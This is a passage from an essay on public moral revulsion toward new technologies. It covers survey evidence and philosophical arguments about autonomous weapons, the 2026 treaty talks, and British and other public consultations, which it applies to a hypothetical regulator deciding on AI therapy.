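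Roughly a third of participants still refused the autonomous drone when it was much safer for the villagers. Some of them may be absolute opponents, but finding out would take a test with larger and larger improvements, like the one Chan and Kurtis have planned. Those who chose the autonomous drone didn't necessarily support such weapons, because they had to pick one of the two options. A person who wanted a worldwide ban could still think it was the lesser evil for this village.

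The experiment also casts doubt on the reasons people gave Ipsos. Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths, but this did not make the autonomous drone more popular. In another survey, 57% of people thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths the drone caused, but these people were no more likely than others to reject it. Many people evidently see accountability as a problem but don't base their choice on it.

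A month later, the researchers asked participants about human dignity, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They found limited evidence that people who were more concerned about dignity were more opposed to the autonomous drone. Concern about mistakes was much more closely connected with people's choices.

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting mistakes had similar effects in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This answers a reasonable worry about the Nigerian scenario, that people might accept almost any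 weapon against terrorists.

### Moral opponents who care about results

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, explain why we can't conclude that most opposition to autonomous weapons was never moral. They sort opponents into four kinds, by whether the person's objection is a moral conviction and whether it concerns what the weapons are or what they do. These invented remarks illustrate each kind.

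| | Objects to what the weapons are | Objects to what the weapons do |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | "A machine must never decide to kill someone." | "It's wrong to use a weapon that kills more children." |
| **No moral conviction** | "War should be a job for soldiers." | "They'll break down and waste our taxes." |

In two large American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had a mixture of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially how well the weapons protected civilians. Someone worried about harm to children has a moral objection, but good enough software would remove it. Better software might not change the mind of someone who would merely rather leave war to soldiers, even though that preference isn't a moral objection.

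A campaigner who reports that most opponents of autonomous weapons have moral objections may be right, and so may a general who predicts that many of them would accept a more accurate weapon. In studies of AI art or companionship, researchers have tended to treat moral and fixed opposition as nearly the same. Opposition to weapons can more easily be moral without being fixed, because the results are deaths, which hardly anyone considers morally irrelevant.

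### Can opinion that moves be public conscience?

Horowitz concluded in 2016 that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, because people's opposition depended on the situation. Carpenter criticised this conclusion, and Horowitz defended it in a blog post. Most people know little about these weapons, and in any real debate politicians and generals would argue that the weapons were needed. An opinion that people would abandon in such a debate is a poor basis for speaking on behalf of humanity. Even a survey question with no context can mislead, because a pacifist will condemn autonomous weapons just for being weapons.

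Carpenter replied in the comments under Horowitz's post that conscience is what people think is moral, not what they think is expedient. Under the law of war, commanders are already supposed to weigh military need against humanity, and public conscience is a guide where the law is unclear. Horowitz had told people about military need but not about humanitarian effects such as civilian deaths, which in Carpenter's view amounted to asking them "to turn their consciences off". Carpenter's own survey had let people explain their answers in their own words, which showed how they weighed ethics against self-interest.

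Carpenter is right that a person can set aside a moral judgment they still hold. Someone who thinks torture is wrong may still want it used when a bomb is ticking, and a pollster who recorded only that preference would miss the moral judgment. The 2026 survey may contain an example. People who thought AI was more dangerous were slightly more in favour of military AI, perhaps because they expected their enemies to have it. Some of them may think autonomous weapons are wrong but still want their own army to buy them.

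But self-interest and conscience are not always easy to separate. Protecting troops sounds like military need to a scholar of international law, but a soldier's parents would call it a moral duty. The objection also does not work against Rosendorf and colleagues, because the benefit they offered participants was fewer civilian deaths. A participant who dislikes the autonomous drone but chooses it to spare villagers is acting on conscience.

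Public opinion can therefore change and still express public conscience, provided that it changes for morally relevant reasons. A public that ignored how many civilians a weapon killed would be a poor authority on the laws of war. If people's answers changed because the weapon had been renamed, that condition would not be met, and the same applies to AI therapy.

The public's objection to autonomous weapons is narrower than campaigners claim. On the evidence so far, most people think a human should choose the targets unless a machine is clearly better at sparing civilians. Only a minority seems to believe that autonomous weapons are wrong however well they work, and it is hard to call a minority view a dictate of the public conscience, especially when half of Indians support the weapons.

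Campaigners can fairly reply that the drone that makes fewer mistakes is hypothetical, and that the people who accepted it were relying on the researchers' description of its accuracy. Until an army shows that it has such a weapon, most people still find the human morally preferable. An army's own figures would not be enough, just as a seed company's trials don't reassure opponents of GM food. The polls can therefore support a ban that lasts until independent tests show that the weapons protect civilians better than soldiers do, but they give much less support to a permanent ban.

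### Respect as a matter of convention

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that public revulsion matters even if it has no legal force and the public has no special insight into right and wrong. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Armies owe some respect even to the enemies they are allowed to kill.
2. What counts as respect depends partly on convention.
3. Widespread revulsion at a way of treating people is a sign that it breaks one of these conventions.
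4. There is widespread revulsion at the idea of sending machines to kill people.
5. So killing people with autonomous weapons breaks a convention of respect.
6. So there is a moral reason not to use these weapons, and to try to ban them.

Sparrow's example is the treatment of corpses. One society burns its dead to honour them, and another considers burning a desecration. Neither custom has to be the correct one. But soldiers who burn an enemy's body, knowing that his family will see it as a desecration, treat him and his family with contempt.

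Unlike Kass, Sparrow needs repugnance only to reveal a shared understanding, not to detect a moral truth, and people's feelings are good evidence of what they find insulting. Showing that the revulsion comes from films or from an ancient fear of parasites would not undermine his argument, because a gesture can be rude even if its origin is silly.

Step 4 is shaky, however. The polls measured opposition. At most about four in ten people said that the weapons crossed a moral line, and nobody knows how many of those felt revulsion. It is also unclear what the convention is. It can't simply be that a killer must recognise the victim as a person, because people have grown used to artillery and cruise missiles, which kill people whom nobody on the other side has seen.

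Sparrow accepts that the revulsion may fade once the weapons are a familiar part of war. If revulsion is the reason against them, that reason would fade too. An army could remove the objection by using the weapons until people got used to them, which seems unfair to those it killed in the meantime.

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves object to an earlier step. They agree that public aversion can count against a technology, but only if people have sound moral reasons for it, since most of what sways public opinion has nothing to do with what is right. Suppose a country at war asks its enemy to send only white soldiers, because its traditions hold that being killed by anyone else is a disgrace. The enemy has no reason to comply, even though the convention is real and the revulsion is sincere.

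Another invented case suggests that this demand for sound reasons is too strict. A country's people hold the superstition that copper pollutes the soul, and they beg their enemy not to use ammunition that contains it. If copper-free ammunition worked just as well, an army that insisted on copper would be needlessly cruel. Respect for the people who hold a convention can be a reason to follow it, whatever the convention is based on. The request for white soldiers differs because granting it would insult the army's non-white soldiers.

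On this middle view, public revulsion is a real reason against using a weapon, but other reasons easily outweigh it. If copper ammunition repelled the public but would end a war sooner and with less suffering, the army should still use it. In a society where touching a stranger with the left hand is offensive, a passer-by should still use both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car. Saving someone's life shows them deeper respect than observing a custom about how to treat them. The view therefore implies that armies may use autonomous weapons despite the public's revulsion if doing so would spare many civilians.

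Most participants in the drone experiment seem to have reasoned similarly. They strongly preferred the human pilot when nothing else was at stake, but gave up that preference to protect the villagers. Their answers make it harder to argue that following the middle view would insult the public, though they don't prove that view right.

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they are fast, need fewer soldiers and keep working when the enemy jams radio signals. None of these advantages saves civilians by itself. Where a piloted drone would do just as well, the public's sense that being killed by a machine is degrading is a good reason to use the piloted one.

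### The treaty talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for new rules by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

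The convention's members met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from a few of its 128 members, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. A group of experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

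The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding agreement. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted many more supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

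In the 2018 poll, 52% of Americans and 59% of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, but their governments still blocked the treaty. Citizens who want a ban can try to elect governments that will support one, but few people choose a president based on the candidates' views on autonomous weapons, and Russians have little choice. Supporters could also negotiate outside Geneva, in a forum that does not require consensus, as governments did with landmines. The resulting treaty would bind only the countries that joined, which probably would not include those with the most advanced weapons.

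On 20 November, the day after President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that AI must not act alone in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

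President Biden and President Xi set a precedent in 2024 when they declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. Each country had its own reasons for the policy, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The Shenzhen understanding may be similar, although a country gives up more by keeping humans in charge of every drone than of a few nuclear launches.

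If the narrower description is correct, the understanding leaves out most of what people told pollsters they objected to. A general could satisfy the requirement that a human be involved in a major action by ordering an offensive, and then release a thousand drones that each select whom to kill.

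## How can governments consult the public about AI without merely counting reactions?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons relied mostly on polls, which can show how many people object but seldom what would change their minds. Governments can also use methods that treat gut reactions differently. Suppose a resident says AI therapy makes their skin crawl. A pollster would record one more opponent. An ethicist might test whether the resident reacts the same way when the question is reworded, and whether any moral principle supports the reaction. A moderator in a discussion group would ask the resident what makes AI therapy feel wrong.

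British authorities have twice used several methods at once to consult the public about a disputed biotechnology, so we can compare what they learned from each method about the same question.

### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An official advisory body had urged it to hold a public debate first, so it held one, called GM Nation?, alongside a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who were the debate's official evaluators, describe how it worked in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005).

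The organisers began with nine small workshops to find out which issues ordinary people cared about. Eight of these were for people who had not been active in the controversy. In June and July 2003, there were six large national meetings, about 40 regional ones and more than 600 local ones, all open to anyone. The organisers' contractors estimated that 20,000 people came. The public also returned 36,553 questionnaires.

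Because the meetings were open to all, they mostly attracted people who already had strong views. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person, and that groups such as the National Federation of Women's Institutes had urged their members to attend. As a check, the organisers recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population into ten closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members researched GM crops themselves and kept diaries.

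Just over half of the active participants did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The closed groups were less certain and more willing to believe that GM crops could do some good. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they wanted to delay the crops rather than abandon them. They asked for more trials, firm regulation and evidence that the crops would benefit society as well as the producers.

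The closed groups filled in the same questionnaire at both meetings. By the second, members were more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits and help developing countries, but also more worried about its risks. McPhetres and colleagues' lessons had made people less worried about GM food, but members of the closed groups chose their own reading, much of it from interested parties. They also discussed whether to trust the government and the seed companies, and a genetics lesson would not remove doubts about that. The groups had only 77 members, and there was no similar group that did no reading, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from what they learned.

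The evaluators also commissioned a survey of the general public, which found 36% against GM food, 13% in favour, and about two in five neither for nor against, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). However, 85% thought too little was known about long-term health effects, so many people who did not oppose GM food were still cautious about it.

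*Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared this sample of 1,363 people with the 36,000 open questionnaires and concluded that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion. The smaller sample was the better guide because collecting more answers does not help if the people who choose to answer differ from those who don't. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, an opposition spokesman said the debate had shown 90% of the public to be against growing GM crops commercially, but responses from people who had volunteered their views could not establish that figure.

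In March 2004, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, because of their effects on farmland wildlife, but agreed in principle to one GM maize, with conditions. When the spokesman asked why the government had held a debate if it meant to ignore the result, Beckett replied that the debate was meant to explore the range of people's concerns and questions, and was never meant as a referendum.

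That was a reasonable purpose, and open meetings suit it well. But a government that asks for people's concerns should answer them. Beckett responded to several, for example by promising rules to keep GM crops apart from conventional ones. She told people who wanted no GM crops under any circumstances that there was "no scientific case for a blanket ban". This didn't answer anyone whose objection was moral. She could have told them that the government understood their objection but did not think it strong enough to stop other people from growing or eating the crops. They would still have disagreed, but they would have known the reason for the decision.

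Many participants had suspected that the government would ignore them, and Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had little influence on policy. A parliamentary committee blamed the government for underfunding the debate and setting "an absurdly tight deadline", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism*. Much of the scientific and economic evidence came out too late for participants to use. Three weeks after Beckett's announcement, the maize's owner, Bayer, dropped its plans to grow it in Britain, saying that the government's constraints made the crop unprofitable (Times Higher Education, *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, 2004). The opponents got the result they wanted even though the government had not accepted their argument.

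### DNA from three people

Mitochondria are parts of the cell with a little DNA of their own, and faults in that DNA can cause severe disease. To stop a mother from passing on such a disease, doctors can remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's egg or embryo and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo. The child then has nuclear DNA from both parents and mitochondrial DNA from the donor, and newspapers wrote of "three-person babies". British law did not allow clinics to offer the treatment, and in 2012 the government asked the regulator of fertility clinics, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to find out what the public thought of changing the law.

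Humphris-Bach (2015), in *Public dialogue*, lists the regulator's five methods:

- Workshops in three cities, at which 30 people of varied backgrounds met twice and learned about the treatment.
- Face-to-face interviews with almost 1,000 people, chosen to match the population.
- Two public meetings, which 92 people attended.
- A focus group for six people affected by mitochondrial disease.
- An online questionnaire open to anyone, which 1,836 people and organisations completed.

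Overall, participants supported the treatment if it was safe and well regulated, mainly because it would let parents have healthy children who were genetically their own. More than half of those interviewed were positive about it, although about half also believed that medical research leads to unforeseen side effects. Patients thought that families should decide for themselves. Opponents outnumbered supporters only in the online questionnaire, and only slightly.

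The regulator's chair, Lisa Jardine, said the government had asked it to "take the public temperature" and that it had found broad support, according to the Progress Educational Trust. BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report* reports that the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, accused the regulator of misrepresenting public support because most respondents to the online questionnaire were opposed.

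The regulator was right about how to count opinion, since GM Nation? had already shown how far volunteers' views can differ from the public's. But the online answers were still useful as a source of arguments. One respondent's good argument against altering embryos would be no weaker because 1,000 people in a representative sample had not thought of it. A regulator that uses a survey to estimate how many people object should still read the open responses to find out why.

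The government's chief medical officer cited the consultation in June 2013 when announcing that it would go ahead. After a further consultation on the draft rules, Parliament approved them in February 2015, and Britain became the first country to allow the treatment. Humphris-Bach credits the consultation with a crucial role, but she worked for Sciencewise, a programme that helped to run it. The public had also agreed with what patients and many scientists already wanted, so the case is weaker evidence that the government was listening than it would be if the public's answer had been inconvenient.

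### Screening attitudes and testing them

Both consultations left officials to decide what to do with what they heard. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a procedure for making that decision. It adapts reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting one's moral principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A person normally does this alone, but in their version the public supplies the judgments and policymakers try to fit them to principles.

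1. Researchers collect public attitudes through large surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries.
2. They screen the data. They check that answers don't depend on wording or passing moods, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Where they can, they compare what people say with what people do.
3. Policymakers, with advice from ethicists, other experts and members of the public, test the remaining attitudes against several serious ethical theories and widely accepted principles.
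4. They give more weight to an attitude the more of these theories support it, and dismiss it if most of them reject it, however popular it is. The resulting policy then goes through the normal democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People preferred saving more lives over fewer, and women over men. Utilitarians, who want the most well-being overall, would save the larger number. So would contractualists, who ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. Strict Kantians, who refuse to trade one person's rights for other people's good, might not. The preference for saving more lives therefore has good but not unanimous support among these theories. None of the three supports favouring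 women, so policymakers should ignore that preference.

If the regulator tried this with AI therapy, all three theories would support the residents' complaint about machines that pretend to care. Deceived clients may be harmed, nobody would choose to be deceived, and deception is disrespectful. The theories would give less support to a ban on honest and effective AI therapy. A utilitarian would look at how many clients recover, and a contractualist would consider that they might be the one on the waiting list. A Kantian might worry about replacing human care, but would also respect a client's informed choice. The regulator would probably keep the demand for honesty and reject the objection to all AI therapy.

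Residents could reply that the result depends on who chose the theories. Human attention matters much more in the ethics of care, which starts from people's relationships with those who depend on them. A Catholic or Confucian adviser might add another theory that favours the residents. Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers who rely on theory alone may pick theories that match their existing views. Their method reduces this danger by consulting the public, but experts still choose the theories and decide which attitudes to screen out as prejudice. An official who finds the residents' view embarrassing could easily classify it as fear of the unfamiliar.

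Screening can also be too lenient. The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers, mostly young men. Savulescu and colleagues still think the preferences are global, partly because the sample was huge and partly because participants mostly leaned the same way regardless of age or sex. But the volunteers in GM Nation? differed from the public in how much they cared about the issue, and comparing answers by age and sex might not have revealed that.

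The regulator could guard against both problems by publishing its screening rules and its list of theories before it sees any results, and by letting objectors add a theory of their own. Afterwards it should publish how many answers each rule removed.

Despite these flaws, a government can learn more from the procedure than from a yes-or-no vote. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums, which they say often miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. Singapore is now using the approach in a national research programme whose subjects include AI, according to a job notice posted by Bauer (2026).

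### Asking what a feeling is about

The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser thinks governments usually make one of two mistakes about public emotion. *Uncertainty risk and moral emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes these as technocracy, in which experts dismiss the public's feelings as irrational, and populism, in which politicians follow those feelings even if they are irrational. In both cases, decision-makers assume that people cannot reason about their feelings.

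In *An emotional deliberation approach to risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) propose using emotions to find out what people value. They give the example of Barendrecht, a Dutch town where the government planned to store carbon dioxide underground. Two ministers told an audience of residents that the decision had already been made, whatever anyone said. The residents were furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan. They were angry partly because they thought it unfair that they should bear the risk, and because they were not being taken seriously. Explaining carbon storage better would not have addressed either complaint, so an official who put the anger down to ignorance would have missed them.

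A regulator following Roeser and Pesch's guidelines could start by explaining what will happen to people's comments and making sure that the outcome is open. It then seats experts and residents together as equals. When someone gets upset, the moderator doesn't tell them to be rational but asks questions such as "What are you afraid of?", "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" and "If you were in charge, how would you solve this problem?" Residents also question and correct each other, which may work better than correction by an expert. If a feeling persists after people have seen the evidence, the moderator looks for another cause, such as distrust of the authorities.

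The resident who feels repelled might first call the machine creepy. If the moderator asks what would make it less creepy, the resident might say that their mother was lonely before she died, and that they can't bear the thought of her telling a machine about it. The moderator could then ask whether having nobody to tell would have been better. The resident may say yes, or may realise that they really want someone to visit lonely people. Midgley argued that a gut feeling sometimes has an objection like this behind it.

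A moderator can also lead people to give reasons that aren't their own. Many people chose "disgusted" when Cusimano and colleagues offered them little else, and a tired resident may likewise accept any respectable reason a moderator suggests. Asking about conditions also assumes that some exist, so moderators should accept "none" as an answer.

Critics often object that public deliberation favours articulate people. Roeser and Pesch agree that ordinary debates exclude people who have not learned to present their feelings as detached arguments, including many in working-class communities. They hope that inviting stories and emotions will help. It probably will, but some people are better than others at telling a moving story to strangers. A client who confides in an AI therapist may be the least willing person in the room to speak, especially after a neighbour has called the practice pathetic.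 Private interviews and written statements would give such people a better chance of being heard.

### Citizens' panels on AI

In a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lot hears evidence and discusses it before making recommendations. Belgium brought together 60 residents over three weekends in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU's Council, to discuss what Europe should do about AI. They presented recommendations to politicians, but negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could at most influence later policy. Joint recommendations also don't show how many participants changed their minds.

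A deliberative poll can show how discussion changes people's views, because participants answer the same questions before and after it. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta and published the results in 2024. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Afterwards they were somewhat more positive about AI, and many accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. A second poll, on AI agents that act for their users, included people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Each poll was held to advise a company, which could ignore the results, and neither led to a law.

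None of the organisers seems to have asked participants, before and after discussion, whether some use of AI was wrong regardless of its benefits, so it is unknown whether discussion weakens or strengthens moral repugnance toward AI. People can become more positive about AI in general while becoming more certain that a particular use is wrong, much as the closed groups in GM Nation? came to expect both more benefits and more risks.

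### Consulting residents about AI therapy

The regulator deciding about AI therapy could combine these methods. Before it starts, it should announce what it has the power to decide, so nobody mistakes the consultation for a referendum.

The regulator could then survey 1,200 residents chosen at random, beginning with an open question about what they think of AI therapy and why, so that they give their own reasons before seeing a list of objections. It could then use Dworkin's filters to help separate moral conviction from contempt for clients.

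Next, the regulator would vary the wording and the facts. Half of the residents, chosen at random, would read about an "AI therapist" and half about a "digital counsellor". Within each group, half would read that clients do as well as they would with a human, and half would read that clients do much better. With 600 people in each group being compared, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

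Suppose 61% of residents oppose the "AI therapist" and 58% oppose the "digital counsellor". The name would then make little difference, consistent with the small framing effects researchers have found for AI so far. But suppose opposition is 70% when the machine is as good as a human and 49% when it is much better. Performance would then matter to about a fifth of residents, and nearly half would object even to the much better machine.

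The regulator should ask those who object to the better machine whether they believe the stated results. If a third of them don't, about 33% of residents believe the results and still object. The regulator could then offer these people specific changes, such as a program that never claims to have feelings and a guaranteed human therapist for anyone who asks. If 12% of residents then drop their objection, 21% still object.

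These figures show how many people object, but give only a rough idea of why. To learn more about their reasons, the regulator could invite 40 residents chosen by lot to a series of hearings. They should hear from clients, people on waiting lists, therapists and committed objectors, and clients should be able to give evidence in private. Objectors should choose their own speakers, so that people who find it hard to explain their view can pick someone who explains it well. At the end, the 40 residents and a similar group who had not attended would answer the survey again for comparison, including the question about prohibiting AI therapy "no matter how great the benefits".

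Finally, the regulator would publish each main objection with what it found and what it did. Part of the result might look like this.

| Objection | What the regulator found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| "The trials were too short." | No trial followed clients for more than a year. | Required the company to follow clients for five years |
| "It pretends to care." | Many objectors would accept a program that made no such claim. | Banned the pretence |
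| "Soon there will be no human therapists left." | Two insurers planned to stop paying for them. | Asked the legislature to protect access to human therapists |
| "A person in despair should have a person." | 21% of residents still objected after every change on offer. | Reported the objection to the legislature in the objectors' own words |

The regulator should publish a draft before it decides, and give the objectors time to say whether it has understood them.
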